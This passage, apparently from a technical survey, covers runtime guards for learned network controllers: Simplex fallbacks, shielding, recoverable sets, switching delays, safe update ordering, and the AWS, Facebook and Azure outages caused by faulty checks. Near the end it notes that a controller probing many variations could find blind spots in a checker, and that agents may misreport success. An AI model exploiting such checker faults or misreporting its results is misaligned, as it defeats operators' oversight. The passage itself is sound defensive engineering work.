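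Queues and loads are harder, because they keep changing even when the guard does nothing. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for keeping a queue within its limit. If the queue holds *q* packets, up to *A* more can arrive in one step and the limit is *Q*, the network must remove at least *q* + *A* − *Q* packets during that step. Suppose the limit is 100, up to 15 packets can arrive and the link can send 12. At 97 packets, the network has to remove 12, which is the most the link can send. If 15 arrive, the queue then holds 100 packets and the network has to remove 15 in the next step, so it must discard some.

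Bilal and colleagues therefore add a condition that applies earlier. Once the queue passes a threshold, the network must remove more packets per step than can arrive. With a threshold of 60 and a margin of 1, the network would have to remove 16 packets per step, for instance by sending 12 and turning 4 away, while the queue still has room for 40 more.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The safe set contains the states in which every invariant holds. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the network in the safe set from then on. It lies inside the safe set, because a state that breaks an invariant is already outside the safe set. The trigger set contains the states in which the guard leaves the learned controller in charge. It must lie inside the recoverable set, with enough margin that the network is still recoverable when the fallback takes over.

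Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, uses these sets for a control loop that balances load among radio cells. The state records how far each cell's load deviates from its target, scaled so that a deviation of 1 means overload. A single cell is enough to show how the sets differ. Let *x* be its deviation and *u* the correction the active controller applies, so that the next deviation is

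*x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u*.

Without a correction, the deviation *x* grows by 20 per cent per step, for example because phones resend lost data. The safe set is |*x*| ≤ 1. The fallback can correct *x* by at most 0.1 in either direction, and the learned controller by at most 0.05.

At *x* = 0.5, growth adds 0.1 and the fallback removes 0.1, so the deviation stays at 0.5. Below 0.5 the fallback can reduce the deviation, and above it the growth exceeds what the fallback can remove. The recoverable set is therefore |*x*| ≤ 0.5, which is half of the safe set. Starting from 0.6 with the fallback at full strength, the deviation rises to 0.62, 0.644 and 0.673 in the first three steps. It reaches 0.93 at step 8 and 1.016 at step 9, which breaks the invariant.

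A guard that tests only the next state detects an unrecoverable state too late. Suppose the deviation is 0.45 and the learned controller proposes a correction of +0.05. The next state is 0.59, which is within the safe set, so the guard allows the correction, even though no later correction can then prevent a breach. The guard continues to find allowed actions until the deviation passes 0.917, when even the strongest correction leads to a state above 1.

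The trigger set has to allow for the worst the learned controller can do in one step. If the deviation is *τ* and the controller pushes it up by 0.05, the deviation after that step is 1.2*τ* + 0.05. This must not exceed 0.5, so *τ* can be at most 0.375.

To repair the proof by induction, the guard has to keep the network in the recoverable set instead of the safe set. From any recoverable state, the fallback leads to another recoverable state, so an allowed action always exists. Premise 2 then holds at every step, provided the network starts in the recoverable set and the designer has worked out that set correctly.

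Al-Eryani shows that some safe states are unrecoverable exactly when the fallback's limit is below (*ρ* − 1)*x*<sub>max</sub>, where *ρ* is the growth factor and *x*<sub>max</sub> the edge of the safe set. In the example this value is 0.2, so increasing the fallback's limit from 0.1 to 0.2 would make the whole safe set recoverable and raise the largest trigger from 0.375 to 0.79. An operator rule that caps how fast settings may change, as in xTRUCE, can shrink the recoverable set if it also applies to the fallback.

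Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to be stronger than the learned controller, so that it can undo what the controller did. This rule is sensible but not always necessary. If both could apply 0.1 in the example, the trigger would fall to 0.33 and the guarantee would still hold.

No fallback is strong enough for every load. In Al-Eryani's simulation with randomly arriving sessions, an attacker's devices added real traffic to one cell. The system stayed in the safe set with up to 2 extra sessions per period but left it with 5. The guard measured the load correctly and switched to the fallback in time, but the fallback could not remove the load fast enough.

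### Simplex: a trusted fallback beside an untrusted controller

Control engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to upgrade control software while a system was running. An untrusted controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller is the fallback. A verified decision module, the guard, switches between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A program can use a fast but unverified sorting routine if it checks the output and keeps a slow, verified routine for when the output is wrong or late. In control, the guard often cannot check whether a command is correct, but it can still execute the command safely if the resulting state is within the range that the simple controller can stabilise. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller should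 stay within the range of a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws.

The fallback can be less capable than the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes capability from authority. The learned controller makes better decisions, but the guard determines whether it may act. A network's fallback might be a fixed division of traffic that wastes capacity but keeps every link below its limit. Sha adds that engineers must verify not only the fallback's logic but also that it runs on time and that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback or the guard.

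*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to neural controllers. One test system was a simulated rover that drives towards a target among obstacles and whose fallback begins with braking. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. With a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors, a state at that speed is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. Before each step, the guard simulates the neural network's proposed action and switches to the fallback if the resulting state would be unrecoverable.

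In the original Simplex design, once the fallback took over, it stayed in charge until someone re-enabled the other controller. Phan and colleagues' system returns control automatically, but only once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This is farther than the distance that triggers the fallback, and the gap keeps the system from switching back and forth at every step. Such switching would be just as disruptive in a network.

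While the fallback is in control, the neural network keeps proposing actions. These are not executed, but a training program penalises the unrecoverable ones. The guard switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural network without the guard in 1,000 runs. Runs with an unrecoverable proposal fell from 100 before the updates to 8 afterwards, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

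The penalties matter, as Phan and colleagues found in a separate experiment that trained controllers to balance a pendulum. Controllers that learned only from the guard's corrected actions made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, whereas those that learned from penalised proposals made none. This supports the earlier concern about Dinh and colleagues' training method, which also uses corrected actions.

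### Checking a recovery plan at every step

Verifying a fallback in advance can be difficult, and there is no general method when the system or its constraints are nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking individual plans while the system runs:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
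2. A second controller, which may also be unverified, adds a sequence of recovery actions to it.
3. The guard predicts the outcome of the whole sequence for every disturbance the designer has provided for.
4. If every predicted state is safe, including those that follow from repeating the last action forever, the guard stores the sequence and executes its first action.
5. Otherwise, or if the check takes too long, the guard executes the next action of the last sequence it accepted.

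Since the guard always holds a safe plan, the system stays safe even if both controllers fail. Mehmood and colleagues prove this by induction, assuming that the guard starts with a safe plan and never accepts an unsafe one. In one test, neural networks steered up to 15 simulated F-16 aircraft across a circle. Aircraft collided without the guard, but with it they stayed at least the required 1,500 feet apart.

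### Shielding: solving a game in advance

In shielded reinforcement learning, the designer computes the allowed actions before the controller starts. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next, such as a surge in traffic, and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never leaves the safe set. The winning region contains all states from which the system can win whatever the environment does, so it is the recoverable set of the best possible fallback.

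The standard algorithm for finding this region starts with the safe set and removes every state from which the environment can force a breach in one step. Some remaining states may now lead unavoidably to a removed state, so the algorithm removes those too, and repeats until nothing changes. In the cell example, the edge of the set moves from 1 to 0.917, then to 0.847 and 0.789, and approaches 0.5.

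Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a water tank that holds 100 litres. With the valve open, the tank gains up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A guard that checked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres, because the level could rise only to 99. The valve would then have to stay open, and the tank could overflow a second later. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close. The game for this small problem has 602 states.

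The resulting guard, called a shield, can remove unsafe options before the controller chooses, like the masking described earlier, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, every state in the winning region has an action that keeps the system in the region, so premise 2 holds. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a breach. Simplex does not guarantee this, because its guard, if paired with a weak fallback, intervenes in states from which a better fallback could still recover.

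### What each approach needs

| | Simplex with a verified fallback | Black-Box Simplex | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Enough to prove where one fallback works | Accurate enough to predict whole plans | A finite model that covers everything the environment may do |
| Fallback | Verified in advance | Any, since the guard checks each plan | Computed with the shield |
| Work in advance | One proof | One safe starting plan | Solving the game for all states |
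| Work per step | Predicting one step | Predicting a whole plan | Looking up the allowed actions |
| Main obstacle to scaling | Proofs for complex systems | Time for each check | Number of states |

None of the three requires knowledge of how the learned controller works. Simplex seems the natural choice for a control loop with a few continuous quantities and an obvious fallback. A shield fits better when the state is a modest number of discrete settings whose rules interact, as with the valve.

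### How much freedom the learned controller keeps

One objection is that such limits are too conservative. In the cell example, the learned controller may act freely in only 37.5 per cent of the safe range. Disturbances reduce this share further. If neighbouring cells can add up to 0.02 per step, the recoverable set shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 and the largest trigger from 0.375 to 0.275. If they can add 0.1, the fallback can barely cancel the disturbance, and only *x* = 0 remains recoverable.

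Part of the loss is avoidable. The trigger of 0.375 is set for the worst proposal, so a guard that tests the actual proposal can allow more. At a deviation of 0.45, for example, it can allow a correction of −0.05, because the resulting deviation of 0.49 is recoverable. Better switching conditions also help. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports experiments on a simulated microgrid, a small local power system, in which the guard took over only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

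Those results depend on a good model of the microgrid. When predictions are less certain, a guard needs a larger margin, and the learned controller may lose much of the range in which it was supposed to outperform the fallback. Strengthening the fallback is often the better option. In the cell example, doubling its strength more than doubles the range in which the learned controller may act.

### Networks too large to compute

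The number of states in a shielding game grows exponentially with the size of the network. With 10 load levels for each of 20 cells, there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to examine them all. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) reports that computing everything in advance requires long calculations, a lot of memory and slow look-ups in a huge database. Its method instead works while the system is running and analyses only the states that the system could reach in the near future. The test case was a two-player version of the computer game Snake.

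A guard that predicts only a few steps ahead can miss slow failures. In the cell example, a five-step prediction from a state of 0.6 shows no breach, but one occurs at step 9 even under the fallback. From 0.51, the breach occurs at step 22. A short prediction is reliable if every predicted path ends in a state already known to be recoverable, but finding such states is a smaller version of the original problem.

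Another approach is to divide the network. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) protects many agents with a set of smaller shields, so no single calculation has to cover every combination. In a radio network, however, load shed by one cell moves to its neighbours, so each cell's shield must either treat the neighbours' actions as disturbances or rely on agreed limits on them. Looser limits shrink the recoverable set (see the figures above).

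A designer can also train a model to approximate a barrier certificate, a function that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set and does not rise on average as the system runs. Its value at the system's starting state is an upper bound on the chance of ever leaving the safe set, so a value of 0.01 means a chance of at most 1 per cent. But a learned function may not meet these conditions everywhere, and it can stop meeting them when the system changes.

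*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests such a function during operation. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when the function's value increases and falls when it decreases. If the function is a valid certificate, the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 during a run, so reaching 20 is a reason to intervene. In a test with a robot policy, the calculation averaged 0.43 milliseconds per step. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict a breach. The method scales better than solving a game, but it provides statistical evidence instead of a guarantee, and the system may leave the safe set before enough evidence has accumulated.

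### A network has nowhere to stop

The third objection is that there may be no known safe fallback. Cars can often pull over and drones can often land, but a network cannot stop in this way while traffic keeps arriving. Black-Box Simplex does not need a fallback verified in advance, but it still needs plans that end in a permanently safe state.

For some networks such a plan exists. In the earlier two-path example, the guard could admit at most 12 Gb/s and send 8 over the upper path and 4 over the lower one. This split stays within both limits as long as the links work, but it turns away any demand above 12 Gb/s, so the operator must decide beforehand that refusing traffic is acceptable. Bilal and colleagues make the same choice explicit for queues. The queue limit can always hold if the network may discard or refuse as much traffic as necessary, but if the operator caps those losses, the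 guard may find no allowed action. It then executes the action with the smallest violation and reports that the guarantee does not apply to that step.

If a system is unstable on its own, the plan has to end with a controller that keeps measuring and correcting. In the cell example, a fixed sequence of corrections can bring the deviation to exactly zero, but once the sequence ends, any small disturbance grows by 20 per cent per step until the system leaves the safe set. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest ending with a controller. Their plan would steer the system into the region where a simple stable controller works, and that controller would take over. The designer would still have to verify something in advance, but only for a small region.

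Even a verified fallback can become unsafe. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system the fallback was designed for. In the two-path example, the split of 8 and 4 no longer works once the upper path breaks. A designer can prepare a separate fallback for each likely failure, but the guard must then detect the failure in time, and the new fallback must be able to recover the system from its current state.

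### How long the switch takes

So far, the fallback has acted at the first step after the network left the trigger set. In practice, measurements take time to arrive, the guard needs time to decide, and the command needs time to reach the equipment. During this delay the learned controller's actions remain in effect. If switching takes one step longer in the cell example, the worst case after one step must not exceed 0.375, so 1.2*τ* + 0.05 ≤ 0.375 and the largest trigger falls to 0.27. Repeating the calculation gives:

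| Extra steps before the fallback acts | Largest trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 6 | none |

With six extra steps, the learned controller could make the cell unrecoverable even when starting from zero deviation, so the guard could never let it control the cell.

*Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) notes that communication between a base station and its external controllers can take dozens of milliseconds. If the deviation grew by 20 per cent every 10 milliseconds, a delay of 50 milliseconds would add five steps and leave almost no trigger set. If it grew by 20 per cent every 100 milliseconds, the same delay would add at most one step. A designer therefore needs to know how much the network can change during the delay.

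The time for the check is also limited. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that deciding, checking and enforcing must all fit into one control period. In a 100-millisecond loop where the decision takes 40 milliseconds and enforcement takes 30, 30 milliseconds remain for the check. A deeper check may find more unrecoverable states, but the extra time it takes also makes more states unrecoverable.

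*Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) measured part of this delay in a system that arbitrates between AI agents in a radio network. Writing new resource limits into the running base-station software took a median of 265 milliseconds in 750 measurements. The paper estimates about seven seconds for the whole loop, which also includes the agents' five-second decision interval and about one second for observation. The arbiter keeps each decision for at least eight seconds so that it does not reverse a change before the effect is visible. The experiment software will not start unless this holding time is longer than the estimated loop delay. A minimum holding time prevents rapid switching, but like the tank's valve, it can also keep a bad setting in place unless the fallback is exempt.

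Placing the guard next to the equipment shortens the delay. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) runs small control programs inside the base station, where a transmission slot lasts 500 microseconds. While the cell was on air, 99.9 per cent of direct calls to such a program took no more than 5.2 microseconds, compared with 181 microseconds through a network connection on the same machine. The platform checks the deadline at three points and skips, discards or rolls back late results. A missed deadline therefore does no direct harm, but the radio is safe only if the settings it falls back to are still safe in the current state.

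*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) presents a method that calculates how long a safety certificate will continue to cover the current state, and switches to a fallback controller once that time no longer exceeds the interval between checks. The method accounts for slow decisions by the main controller, but its proof assumes that switching to the fallback takes no time. Designers must also verify in advance that the fallback is safe in every state where it may take over.

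*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) shows that a correction can lose most of its benefit if it arrives late. In its simple simulation of one cell, the system's behaviour changed when a new model took over. The accumulated performance deficit averaged 47.0 if the new model took full control at once, 20.5 if the old settings were restored when performance fell below a threshold, and 7.6 if the new model was phased in gradually, with less weight whenever the cell became unstable. Gradual phasing thus cut the deficit by 83.9 per cent compared with the immediate change when corrections took effect at once, but by only 5.6 per cent when they arrived 40 steps late. The relevant specification from 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, sets no limit on this delay, so a designer has to measure it in each network before choosing a trigger.

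## Errors in predicting what a change will do

Premise 3 of the guarantee requires the guard to predict correctly the effects of each change and of disturbances. If the prediction is wrong, a harmful change can pass even when the invariants are right and the measurements accurate. The network may pass through unchecked states between the old rules and the new ones, or it may have changed since the check. A link may fail later, a switch may not carry out its command, and the guard itself may contain a bug.

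### States that occur during an update

Suppose the old rules send packets from switch A to switch B and then to the destination, and the new rules send them from B to A and then to the destination. Neither set of rules contains a loop. But if B changes first, the two switches send packets back and forth to each other until A changes too. If A changes first, both switches briefly send packets straight to the destination, and no loop forms.

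A checker that tests one rule at a time, as VeriFlow does, accepts both changes if switch A's rule comes first. The check protects the network only if the switches apply the rules in that order. If the controller sends both rules at once, and switch A takes 200 milliseconds to apply its rule while switch B takes 10, a loop exists for 190 milliseconds. To prevent the loop, the guard has to hold back B's rule until A confirms that it has applied its own.

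Changing one switch at a time is slow, so controllers group changes into rounds. The switches in a round may finish in any order, and the next round begins when all of them have finished. A round of 20 switches has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible states. *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees* (Foerster, 2026) gives a test that covers all of them without listing them. The guard draws the current rule of every switch and adds the new rules of the switches in the round. The round is safe exactly when this graph has no loop. A loop in the graph uses only one rule from each switch, and the switches in the round can finish in any order, so some order would produce that loop.

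In the example, the graph for a round with both switches contains A → B and B → A, so the round fails. If A goes in the first round and B in the second, both rounds pass.

Finding the shortest safe schedule is much harder than checking that a given schedule is safe. Foerster proved that deciding whether two rounds are enough is NP-complete, even when a safe three-round schedule is already known, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Changing as many switches as possible in the first round can make the whole schedule longer. The learned controller or a separate planner can search for a schedule, and the guard only has to test each round.

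### Keeping old and new rules apart

*Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes an update that could open a security hole. An entry switch divides traffic among three filters. At first, filter 1 blocks remote logins by guests, while filter 2 lets all student traffic through. Under the new rules, guests go to filter 2, which must now block their logins, and students go to filter 3. If the entry switch changes first, guests can log in through filter 2. If filter 2 changes first, it blocks students. The safe order is to move the students, wait until their last packets have left filter 2, change filter 2 and then move the guests. For some updates, such as one that swaps the roles of two filters, no safe order exists.

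Changing every switch at the same instant would not solve the problem, because packets already in the network would meet old rules at one switch and new rules at the next. Reitblatt and colleagues solve it with version numbers, in what they call a two-phase update:

1. The controller installs the new rules on the inner switches beside the old ones. They match only packets that carry the new version number, so they have no effect yet.
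2. The switches at the edge begin to stamp arriving packets with the new number.

Once the last packets with the old number have left, the controller can delete the old rules. Every packet follows either the old rules or the new rules for its whole path. If a condition on a single packet's path holds under both sets of rules, it therefore holds throughout the update, so the guard has to check only those two configurations. Reitblatt and colleagues also proved the converse, that an update preserving every such condition must never mix old and new rules for a single packet.

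The main drawback of a two-phase update is that it uses extra memory, which is scarce on switches. In tests on emulated networks with 48 switches, the worst-affected switch held 80 to 100 per cent more rules than usual during the update. A variant that gives new version numbers only to the paths that change reduced the increase to between 9 and 66 per cent for ordinary routing. It often saved no memory for multicast, which delivers the same data to many receivers, because one change can alter almost every path.

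The method keeps packets on permitted paths but does not prevent a path from being overloaded. In the earlier two-path network, the upper path may carry up to 8 Gb/s and the lower path up to 4 Gb/s. Suppose one customer sends 3 Gb/s over the lower path, another sends 3 Gb/s over the upper path, and a controller swaps their routes. If the second customer's traffic moves first, the lower path has to carry 6 Gb/s, even though every packet follows a permitted path. A guard with a capacity invariant still has to check the order of the moves.

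### When routers work out their own routes

A configuration edit is harder to carry out in steps, because the routers compute the forwarding rules themselves. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (Wang, Zhang and Mahajan, 2026) describes a content provider that wanted to replace four routing sessions between two data centres with two of another type. These six changes can produce only 64 configurations, but experienced operators needed a month to plan the order, and both their first plan and its revision would have sent some traffic on a long detour partway through.

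Wang and colleagues built Smoothie, a planner that represents each change as a yes-or-no variable and simulates all combinations together. It completed most planning tasks in less than an hour and grouped up to thousands of changes into at most three steps. They also tried a language model, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, as the planner, and it was more accurate when given Smoothie's list of safe states. This again divides the work between a model that searches and a program that determines what is safe.

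Smoothie models the network only after the routers have settled on their routes. *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (2025) measures what happens before then. After a single routing event, violations such as temporary loops lasted several minutes in extreme cases, and some violations were unavoidable when a route was withdrawn. In those cases, no guard can enforce an invariant in every state the network reaches. An operator can only require the invariant to hold once routes have settled, perhaps with a time limit on settling. Wang and colleagues suggest combining Smoothie with tools that split a change into smaller steps to keep the network safe while routes settle.

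### A check that went stale

On the night of 19 October 2025, a check that was no longer valid contributed to a major failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses, and automated software keeps its DNS records up to date.

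One part of this software, the planner, regularly issues a new plan that lists the machines to which each name should point. Three independent programs, the enactors, apply the plans. Before an enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the names one by one. With invented plan numbers, the failure unfolded like this:

1. Enactor 1 compares plan 101 with plan 100, which is in force, and the check passes.
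2. Enactor 1 runs into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the planner issues many newer plans and enactor 2 applies plan 140.
3. Enactor 1 reaches DynamoDB's main name in the region and overwrites plan 140 with plan 101.
4. Enactor 2 runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140. This includes plan 101, which is now in force.

The name then had no addresses, and the damaged records kept any enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. New connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted into the following afternoon.

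Let *n* be the number of the plan an enactor is applying and *c*(*t*) the number of the plan in force at time *t*. The enactor checked that *n* > *c*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) when it started, at *t*<sub>0</sub>, but a safe replacement requires *n* > *c*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) when it writes the plan, at *t*<sub>1</sub>. In the example, the check passed because 101 > 100, but the plan in force was number 140 by the time the enactor wrote plan 101, so the condition no longer held.

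Repeating the check just before each write would have shortened the gap between check and write from the whole delay to an instant, and would very probably have stopped plan 101. An atomic check removes the gap because it compares the plan numbers and writes the plan in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The enactors already wrote each plan in a single uninterruptible step, but this ensured only that a name received one complete plan, which could still be an old one.

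The clean-up also needed an atomic check that would let it delete a plan only if no name was using it. With this check alone, plan 101 would have stayed in use with an outdated list of machines until an enactor applied a newer plan. An invariant requiring every name to have at least one address would also have blocked the deletion. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and said it would fix the timing error and add protection against incorrect plans before turning it on again.

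A guard can apply the same remedy by giving the network's state a version number and refusing any proposal it checked against an earlier version. However, if other changes arrive at random, one every five minutes on average, a sixteen-minute configuration check has only about a 4 per cent chance of finishing before the next change. The guard then has to delay other changes during the check, or keep separate version numbers for parts of the network that do not affect each other.

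### Link failures after the check

In the two-path network, a split of 6 and 4 Gb/s stays within both limits as long as both paths work. If the upper path fails, the switch at the entrance automatically moves that path's traffic to the lower path, which then receives 10 Gb/s but can carry only 4. As with forwarding rules, the guard has to account for this possible failure when it checks the proposal.

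Link failures are common in large networks. Liu, Kandula and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Engineering with Forward Fault Correction*, studied a wide-area network in which a link failed every 30 minutes on average. They simulated single link failures with real traffic data, and in a quarter of cases at least one link received at least 20 per cent more traffic than it could carry. A central controller may need tens of seconds to relieve such congestion.

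Forward fault correction allows only traffic splits that keep every link within its capacity after any combination of up to *k* failures. In the two-path network with *k* = 1, either path must be able to carry all the traffic alone. The lower path can carry only 4 Gb/s, so the network may accept only 4 Gb/s of traffic instead of 12. Having more paths reduces this loss of usable capacity. With *m* equal paths, of which any *k* may fail, *k*/*m* of the capacity must stay free. For one failure, that is half the capacity with two paths but only a sixth with six.

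This calculation assumes that the remaining paths do not share a bottleneck. *ReWeave* (2025) gives an example in which four paths carry 1.2 units of traffic. When one fails, the other three all cross a link with a capacity of 1, so that link is congested however the traffic is divided among them.

The number of possible failure combinations is another obstacle. A network with 1,000 links has about 167 million combinations of up to three failures. Liu and colleagues consider only the worst combination instead of listing them all. Suppose a flow has four separate paths, with 5, 4, 3 and 2 Gb/s reserved for it. Two paths can fail in six ways. The worst is losing the 5 and 4 Gb/s paths, which leaves 5 Gb/s, so a flow of up to 5 Gb/s survives all six. Their method expresses this remaining capacity, the sum of the smallest reservations, as a short set of linear constraints. On a network with about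 100 switches and 1,000 links, the calculation took 1.2 seconds at a high level of protection, whereas listing the combinations took more than 12 hours.

In simulations of networks with plenty of spare capacity, protection barely reduced throughput. Busy networks carried more than 90 per cent of the traffic they would have carried without it, and lost 7 to 130 times less data. The reduction in throughput is smaller still if low-priority traffic, such as backups, can use the reserved capacity until high-priority traffic needs it after a failure. High-priority traffic then lost almost no data and total throughput hardly changed, although in one network the low-priority traffic lost more data than before. Part of the reduction also comes from the method itself. Jiang, Rao and Tawarmalani showed in *PCF* that networks using forward fault correction carry far less traffic under failures than they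 could, and proposed mechanisms that waste less capacity.

Operators already run checks of this kind. *A General and Efficient Approach to Verifying Traffic Load Properties* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its verifier had been in daily use on a working wide-area network for several months and had found failures that would overload links. But a guarantee for two failures does not cover three, and one accident can cut several links at once. *Raha* presents a tool that looks for probable degradation under arbitrary failures combined with shifts in traffic.

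A learned controller can also adapt after a failure. In tests on a European research network, *Geminet* (2025) found that learned systems that accounted for the lost capacity did better than one that relied on automatic rerouting. Adapting shortens the congestion that follows a failure, but only spare capacity prevents congestion before the controller reacts.

### Switches that do not carry out a command

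A switch may fail to apply a new rule and keep forwarding packets under the old one. According to Liu and colleagues, Google reported that 0.1 to 1 per cent of configuration updates failed, and their own experiments with switches from two manufacturers gave similar rates. At 1 per cent, an update to 100 switches has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, so a guard that assumes every switch applies its new rules will mispredict the result of most updates of that size.

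Waiting for every confirmation keeps the network safe but can stall an update, because a single slow switch can hold up the next step. In simulations with realistic delays, 40 per cent of updates made in steps to avoid congestion did not finish within five minutes.

Forward fault correction can tolerate failed updates too. In one example, a controller has to add a flow of 10 units, which fits only after two switches have moved other traffic out of the way. The controller can safely admit 4 units at first if both switches might fail to do so, or 7 if at most one might. Once both switches have confirmed the change, the flow can grow to 10. This limit is temporary, whereas the capacity reserved for link failures has to stay free all the time.

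### Faults in the checker

The guard is a program and can itself contain errors. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, now Meta, lost its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. According to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021), a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity during routine maintenance took down every connection in it. An audit tool should have stopped the command but failed to because of a bug.

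A second safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing their addresses to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, because this usually means something is wrong at their location. When the backbone went down, every location lost contact with the data centres at once. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

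Facebook has not explained the bug in its audit tool, and a spokesman had nothing to add to the original report when Communications of the ACM asked about it. The outage shows that a guard can fail completely, but it is unclear which part of this one failed. The tool may have predicted the wrong effect, or it may have predicted the harm correctly and failed to block the command.

*Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) describes an outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in July 2026, in which a faulty analysis selected all the optical devices that connected a data centre to the outside. The safety checks tested each device separately, not the effect of isolating all of them at once. Their designers had never expected a request to isolate all of a data centre's devices.

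The guard has to test the combined result, as it does when two proposals would each fit on a link but together overload it. A fixed cap on how many devices one change may affect would add a second safeguard that does not depend on a correct prediction. After its own outage, AWS announced a similar limit on how much capacity a single load balancer may remove when health checks fail.

### What these outages mean for learned control

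The outages in these three reports involved ordinary automation and routine operations, and none of the reports lists a trained model as a cause. The reports also don't show how often guards fail, because a check that stops a harmful change does not lead to a public report.

They still matter for learned control, because the faults were in the checks. A check that fails with ordinary automation cannot be trusted to contain a learned controller, which may also expose more of the check's faults. A check with a bug misses the same kind of proposal every time, rather than missing proposals at random as Ray's formula assumes. If the bug is triggered only by a request that no engineer would make, it can go unnoticed for years, but a controller that tries thousands of variations may find it within days.

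The narrower a controller's interface, the fewer kinds of change the guard has to predict. A controller that can output only traffic splits, for example, cannot send a maintenance command to every router. Language-model agents with access to a router's command line have the widest interface, so faults in the guard matter most for them.

A second, independently written checker would help. If each checker misses one bad proposal in a thousand and their errors are independent, together they miss only one in a million. But if they share a model of the network, they will make many of the same mistakes. Operators can also send known harmful commands to a test copy of the guard after every software update, to confirm that it still blocks them.

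### Staged rollout and rollback

The main response to all these problems is to test a change as well as predict its effects. Operators can apply it to a small part of the network first, watch the result, and then extend or undo it. A faulty change that disconnects 100 sites for 30 minutes causes 3,000 site-minutes of outage. If operators try it at one site first, and notice the fault and undo the change within 10 minutes, it causes at most 10 site-minutes. Bilal and colleagues propose that agents with more authority should face stricter requirements for staging changes, preparing for rollback and providing evidence.

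Applying the change in stages would probably have limited the Facebook outage. If routers had left service a few at a time, the load on the others would have risen before the last connection was gone. Staging offers less protection against the AWS fault, which required an unusual delay at a particular moment and could have passed every stage of a rollout.

Rolling back a change requires a working connection to the equipment. Facebook's engineers lost both their normal access and the separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools depended on DNS, which was unavailable. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further.

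Even when operators have access, restoring the old settings does not always restore the old state. AWS repaired its DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but by then many of its physical servers were no longer registered with the system that manages them. That system had to register so many again that the attempts timed out before finishing. Launches of new virtual machines did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m.

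A rollback is also a change that the guard has to check. In the first example of this section, the controller must undo the changes in reverse order, because the loop appears if A returns to its old rule before B does. Facebook restored its services gradually for a similar reason. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of demand could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes.

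### Evidence gathered after the change

Staging and rollback depend on someone noticing that a change has failed. An agent may report success because every router accepted its commands, even though a neighbouring router never learned the new route. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, which does not let agents decide whether they have finished.

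For each task, a contract fixed in advance lists the observations that would prove success. Each entry specifies the exact query, the router it goes to, the condition the answer must meet and how recent the answer must be. For example, to show that two routers recognise each other, the contract requires one observation from each. Trusted software, which the agents cannot alter, sends the queries and records the answers.

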